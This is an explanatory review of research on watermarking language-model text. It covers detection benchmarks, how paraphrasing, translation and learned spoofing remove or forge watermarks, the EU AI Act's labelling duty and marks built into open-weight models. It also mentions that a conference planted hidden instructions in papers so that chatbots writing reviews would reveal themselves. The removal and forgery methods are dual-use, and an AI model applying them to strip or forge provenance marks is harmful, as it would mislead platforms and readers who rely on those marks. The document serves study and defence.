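Giboulot and Furon tested the benchmark's two leading schemes on its 296 prompts and called their performance on Llama 2 7B-chat "abysmal". The two papers conflict less than this suggests, because Giboulot and Furon allowed one false alarm in a million instead of one in fifty and cut the texts off at 256 tokens. By a normal approximation, the stricter threshold requires about 5.4 times as much text. In the benchmark, the schemes needed 114.5 and 100 tokens for detection at temperature 1. Those figures would rise to roughly 610 and 540, more than twice the 256-token limit. When Giboulot and Furon let Llama 2 write up to 1,024 tokens, detection was close to 100% at the same false alarm rate of one in a million.

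WaterMax gets its evidence from whole passages. The model writes several ordinary drafts of a short chunk, the software keeps the one that scores highest on the detector's test, and the model continues from there. Choosing among complete texts would be impractical at this false positive rate, since it would take about three million drafts to have a 95% chance of finding one that passes. In theory, choosing among 15 drafts for each of nine chunks gives a 96% detection rate while generating only as much text as 15 complete drafts.

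In the experiments, the detector caught nearly all WaterMax texts at every temperature, with little increase in perplexity. But WaterMax took about 30 minutes to produce the 296 texts on one graphics card, compared with six minutes for distribution shift or the exponential scheme. That fivefold increase would matter to a company serving millions of users.

Detection also depended on the model. All the schemes were easy to detect on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with high entropy. They were harder to detect on Llama 3 8B and hardest on Llama 2, the benchmark's main model, so newer models do not necessarily make detection harder.

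*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) found a different ranking when a language model added the watermarks by rewriting existing texts. Its main test used 100 passages from Dickens, each about 200 tokens long. With ordinary sampling, the exponential scheme, which the paper calls Gumbel-max, gave the best balance between the quality of the rewriting and the strength of the watermark. WaterMax was weak, perhaps because its drafts must all restate the same sentence and so differ too little to offer much choice.

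This agrees with the benchmark's results at a similar temperature. Fernandez and colleagues sampled at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.2, and the exponential scheme also leads in the benchmark at temperature 1. The exponential scheme's tendency to repeat itself also matters less in this setting, since a publisher usually needs to rewrite a document only once. The other schemes improved a lot with beam search, which develops several versions of a text in parallel and keeps the most promising. Beam search does not work with the exponential scheme, because its rule allows only one next token. The best scheme therefore depends partly on how much computing time the operator can spend on each text.

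Fernandez and colleagues also found code hard to watermark. They rewrote more than 1,100 short Python programs with the exponential scheme and set the false positive rate at 0.1%. At temperature 1, 92% of Llama 3.1 8B's rewritten programs passed their tests, but the detector caught only 3% of those that passed. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increased detection to 29% but cut the pass rate to 71%. These detection rates are not directly comparable with the benchmark's 40% and 58%, because the programs were short and the threshold was stricter.

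Detection was worse with a larger model. Llama 3.3 70B still passed 90% of the tests at a temperature of 1.4, but the detector found the watermark in essentially none of its programs. The model gave one token such a high probability at each step that even the higher temperature left almost no randomness for the watermark to use.

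## Can watermarks help against disinformation and other misuse?

Watermarks can help identify text that people copy from a chatbot nearly unchanged, but they are much less useful against an organised influence campaign. In *Mark My Words*, Piet and colleagues list propaganda, phishing emails, fake news and college essays among the misuses that make detection worthwhile. But they test watermarks against an adversary much like the essay writer. They reason that a student who uses a language model to save time won't spend that time on technically difficult ways to remove a watermark.

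An influence operation has more incentive to remove watermarks than a student who would have to learn how for one essay, because it can set up a rewriting step once and apply it to thousands of texts. It can also choose a model that doesn't watermark its output.

### What influence operations write

In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The operations had used its models to write comments and articles and to translate text, among other things. OpenAI saw no sign that using the models had meaningfully increased their audience.

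A watermark is hard to detect in a single short comment. If each token has a 68% chance of being green, as in the earlier examples, a test with a 2% false positive rate detects the watermark in a 20-token comment only about 18% of the time. Ten different comments of that length from the same account add up to 200 tokens, in which the test would almost always detect it. A platform that already suspects a group of accounts could therefore use a watermark to confirm its suspicion, provided the accounts don't just repeat the same slogans.

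Articles are long enough to test individually for a watermark. Researchers at Clemson University found that DCWeekly, a website linked to a Russian campaign, had used an OpenAI model to rewrite news stories. They could tell because the operators had left parts of their instructions to the model in some of the published articles. A watermark might help detect more careful operators who don't make that mistake.

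A watermark is evidence only that a model wrote the text, and the text may be true. Many people use the same models to translate or polish honest reports, so a platform that deleted every watermarked post would delete a lot of harmless writing.

### Editing and paraphrasing

Piet and colleagues tested how well the two best schemes survive rewriting, using the settings that had needed the fewest tokens. Translating texts into Russian and back removed the watermark less than 20% of the time at all but one temperature. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 removed it at least 60% of the time.

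The introduction to the same paper gives 50% for paraphrasing, but the results section it cites reports at least 60%. The higher figure is probably right, since the 2023 version, *Mark My Words*, gives 60% in both places. Other settings might resist paraphrasing better, but a high tamper-resistance score (R) does not guarantee this, because R excludes paraphrasing. In the final version, GPT-3.5 can remove the mark from nearly 70% of texts even when R is 1, the maximum.

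In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested more schemes at a stricter false positive rate of 1%. Their platform, WaterPark, includes ten watermarks and twelve attacks. One of the schemes, by Zhao and colleagues, is a version of distribution shift that uses the same green list for every token. The table shows the percentage of texts that the detector still caught in WaterPark's main experiment, in which a model with 14 billion parameters wrote conclusions for academic papers. Dipper is the paraphrasing model that Piet and colleagues also used.

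| Edit | Green list depends on preceding words | Fixed green list | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Synonyms | 88.7 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| Typos | 22.2 | 93.0 | 95.6 |
| Dipper paraphrase | 48.5 | 87.7 | 56.0 |
| Translation to French and back | 22.2 | 92.1 | 66.7 |

The fixed list has a simple advantage. When an editor changes one word, the words after it keep their colours.

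The size of the advantage is uncertain. In another WaterPark experiment with the same strength of paraphrasing, the detector caught 92% of texts with the fixed list and 86% with the context-dependent one. At a higher strength, it caught 85% and 55%. Some of the results also look noisy. More marked text should make detection easier, but when the researchers inserted marked passages into human-written text, the detection rate for the fixed list was 86% with a tenth of the text marked and 71% with a quarter marked.

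Liang and colleagues say their result corrects Piet and colleagues, to whom they attribute the view that a fixed list is "not robust due to its context-free design". The final version of the benchmark does not make this claim. It mentions Zhao and colleagues' scheme but leaves the fixed list out of its comparison of randomness sources. Its results suggest the opposite, since watermarks were less resistant to tampering when they used longer windows of preceding words. A fixed list is equivalent to a window of zero words, so the two papers largely agree.

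The fixed list has a different weakness. It always favours the same words, so an outsider who collects enough text can work out which ones, as *OpenStamp* points out. Knowing them would help someone remove or forge the watermark.

In WaterPark's tests, a single rewrite by ChatGPT, a stronger paraphraser, brought detection below 30% for every watermark, and a few more rounds brought it below 15% even for the fixed list and the exponential scheme. Liang and colleagues note that such a capable model may fall outside their threat model, which generally assumes that the attacker's model is weaker than the one that wrote the text. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who has only a small model, but poor for a propagandist with access to several good chatbots.

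Newer watermarks have had mixed success against paraphrasing. OpenStamp chooses its green list based on the meaning of the preceding text, so a paraphrase tends to lead to the same list. After another language model paraphrased the watermarked texts, OpenStamp's detector still caught 91% of those from Llama 2 and 79% of those from Mistral, at a 1% false positive rate. For a version of distribution shift trained into the same models, the detection rate was about 60% on each.

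te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, had less success with a mark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. They train a few secretly chosen sub-networks to favour green tokens. Paraphrasing reduced detection from 95% to 35% on one model and from 92% to 57% on another. To find the mark, the detector has to work out which tokens passed through the secret sub-networks, and rewriting changes both the words and their paths.

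Piet and colleagues accept that a sufficiently sophisticated attacker can remove any watermark. But if the attacker paraphrases the text with a second chatbot that also marks its output, the paraphrase loses one company's watermark and gains another's. Their experiments do not capture this effect. How much protection the second watermark gives depends on how many companies use watermarks and whether an investigator can check for all of them.

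### Forged watermarks

Spoofing means producing text that carries a company's watermark but that the company's model did not write. Someone could use a forged watermark to blame a company for hateful or false text, or to make a genuine human account look machine-written. Some watermarks encode which customer requested the text, and forging one of those could incriminate an innocent customer.

The simplest way to forge watermarked text is to take a genuine passage and change a few words. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while leaving nearly all of the watermark in place. Tamper resistance makes this unavoidable, because a watermark designed to remain detectable after a student edits the text will also remain detectable after a forger does.

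A forger who wants to add a watermark to arbitrary text, which is called spoofing, has to learn which tokens the watermark favors from a large sample of the model's output. Piet and colleagues don't include spoofing in their benchmark, but they estimate that it takes tens of thousands of generated texts and suggest changing the key regularly to limit it. A longer hashing window also makes the favored tokens harder to learn.

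Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) found in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* that learned forgeries leave traces. A forger knows which tokens are green only when they follow sequences that appeared in the sample the forger learned from. In forged text, green tokens therefore tend to appear after those sequences, while the colours elsewhere are closer to chance. The real watermarking software has the key, so it does equally well whether or not a sequence was in the sample.

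The test measures the correlation, r, between the colour of each token and how common its sequence is. For a text of T tokens, the simplest version computes

Z = r · √T

If the text is genuine, Z behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so a value far from zero suggests forgery. In a text of 100 tokens, a correlation of 0.1 gives a Z of only 1, which is weak evidence. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same correlation gives a Z of 3.2, and a value that far from zero would occur by chance in fewer than two of every thousand genuine texts.

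Genuine text can also show some correlation, because common phrases often leave little choice of next word, which limits how much the watermark can favor green words. Gloaguen and colleagues allow for this by having the model write a new text from the first 25 tokens of the suspect one and comparing the two correlations. Their tests worked against every learning-based method of forgery they tried, and could be made as reliable as desired with enough text, which an investigator can get by combining several texts from the same source.

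The evidence is encouraging for a company that wants to disown a long article or a whole campaign, but less useful for disowning a single forged comment. The tests target forgeries by someone who has learned to imitate the watermark, so they can't be relied on to catch genuine text with a few altered words, and they can't help if the key has leaked.

### Which companies mark their text

By late 2026, Google and Anthropic had committed to watermarking their models' text with versions of SynthID. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed an accurate text watermark, but it had not released the tool. The company worried that people could get around the watermark by rewording the text with another model, and that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

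Most providers do not publicly disclose whether they use watermarks, according to *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). This makes it hard for a newspaper or school to know what it means when a detector finds no watermark. The text may come from a person, from a model that does not use watermarks, or from a watermarked model whose output was later edited.

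Even when a company marks its text, others need a way to check for the mark. In 2023 Piet and colleagues imagined that each company would keep its key secret and offer a detection service. They also mentioned publishing the key, which would let anyone run the test but also let anyone forge the mark. With separate services, a platform would have to submit a suspicious post to every company whose model might have written it.

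People can sometimes get a chatbot to watermark its text without help from the company that runs it. Liu and colleagues study prompts that instruct a chatbot to include a statistical pattern in its answer, for example by favoring words that start with certain letters. The machine learning conference ICML used a similar method in 2026 to catch reviewers who had a chatbot write their reviews. It put instructions in the submitted papers and flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

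This succeeded against the kind of casual user that Piet and colleagues have in mind, because the conference controlled a document that careless reviewers would hand to the chatbot. Nobody outside a propaganda operation controls its prompts like this. Models also follow such instructions unevenly. Liu and colleagues asked 14 leading models to favour a given set of tokens, the closest equivalent to a green list, and the best model produced a detectable pattern in only 12% of its answers.

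### From voluntary commitments to law

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on labelling AI-generated content. *Mark My Words* pointed out that these covered audio and video but not text. Piet and colleagues thought their results could inform such policies, since the results showed that watermarking text was also feasible.

The European Union has since passed a binding law that covers text. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The methods must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market were given a few more months to comply. The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or do not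 substantially change what the user wrote.

Article 50 does not require a statistical watermark, so a provider might instead use metadata or keep a searchable record of its output. The first draft of a voluntary code of practice, published in December 2025, called for combining several techniques because no single one was sufficient. This makes sense for text because metadata attached to a file is lost when someone copies the words into a post. A statistical watermark survives copying, but it works only if the text is long enough and the model has enough freedom in its choice of words.

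Article 50 also requires people who publish AI-generated text to disclose that it is artificial if it is meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Legitimate news sites can easily comply, but a covert influence operation will ignore the rule, so its text will be identifiable as AI-generated only if the model's provider has marked it.

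### Models that anyone can download

The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, but marking their output is technically difficult. The watermarks in the benchmark are part of the software that chooses each token. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it with different software. A watermark can survive this only if it is built into the parameters themselves.

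One way to do that is to train a model to imitate a watermarked model's output, and another is to edit the parameters directly. OpenStamp changes only the last layer, which produces the logits, and its detector caught at least 99% of unedited texts at a 1% false positive rate. But the detector compares how likely the text is under the marked and unmarked models, and the usual score for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. OpenStamp therefore lacks what makes ordinary watermarks attractive, a known risk of false accusation.

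People who download models also modify them, often with no intention of removing a watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) examined four common changes: storing the parameters at lower precision, removing some of them, merging models and further training. It found that lower precision does little harm to watermarks, and OpenStamp's tests support this. Further training weakens watermarks much more. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues started with watermarks that were detectable in about 98% of texts. After they trained the models further on a particular subject, such as mathematics, detection fell to between 15% and 25% in that subject and between 28% and 40% elsewhere.

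Merging, which combines the parameters of several models, takes little compute and is popular, with more than 40,000 merged models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Scharff and colleagues prepare the watermark for merging by blending the marked model with its unmarked original at each training step and training the blend to produce marked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51.

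Other designs also last longer than the early ones. After 1,000 steps of further training, te Lintelo and colleagues could still detect their mark in 60% to 66% of texts, compared with 17% to 19% for a distribution-shift mark trained into the same models. They designed it to trace stolen models, but people could modify an openly released model in the same way. When the OpenStamp researchers trained a marked Llama 2 to follow instructions, detection stayed at 100% on news text but fell to 70% on answers to instructions.

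These results suggest that built-in watermarks could identify much of the text from people who download a model and use it with few changes. OpenStamp and the method from te Lintelo and colleagues both require the company to keep the unmarked parameters secret, because anyone with both versions can compare them and find the watermark. Neither method can protect models whose original parameters are already public, so an influence operation can keep using those models no matter how many companies watermark their new ones.
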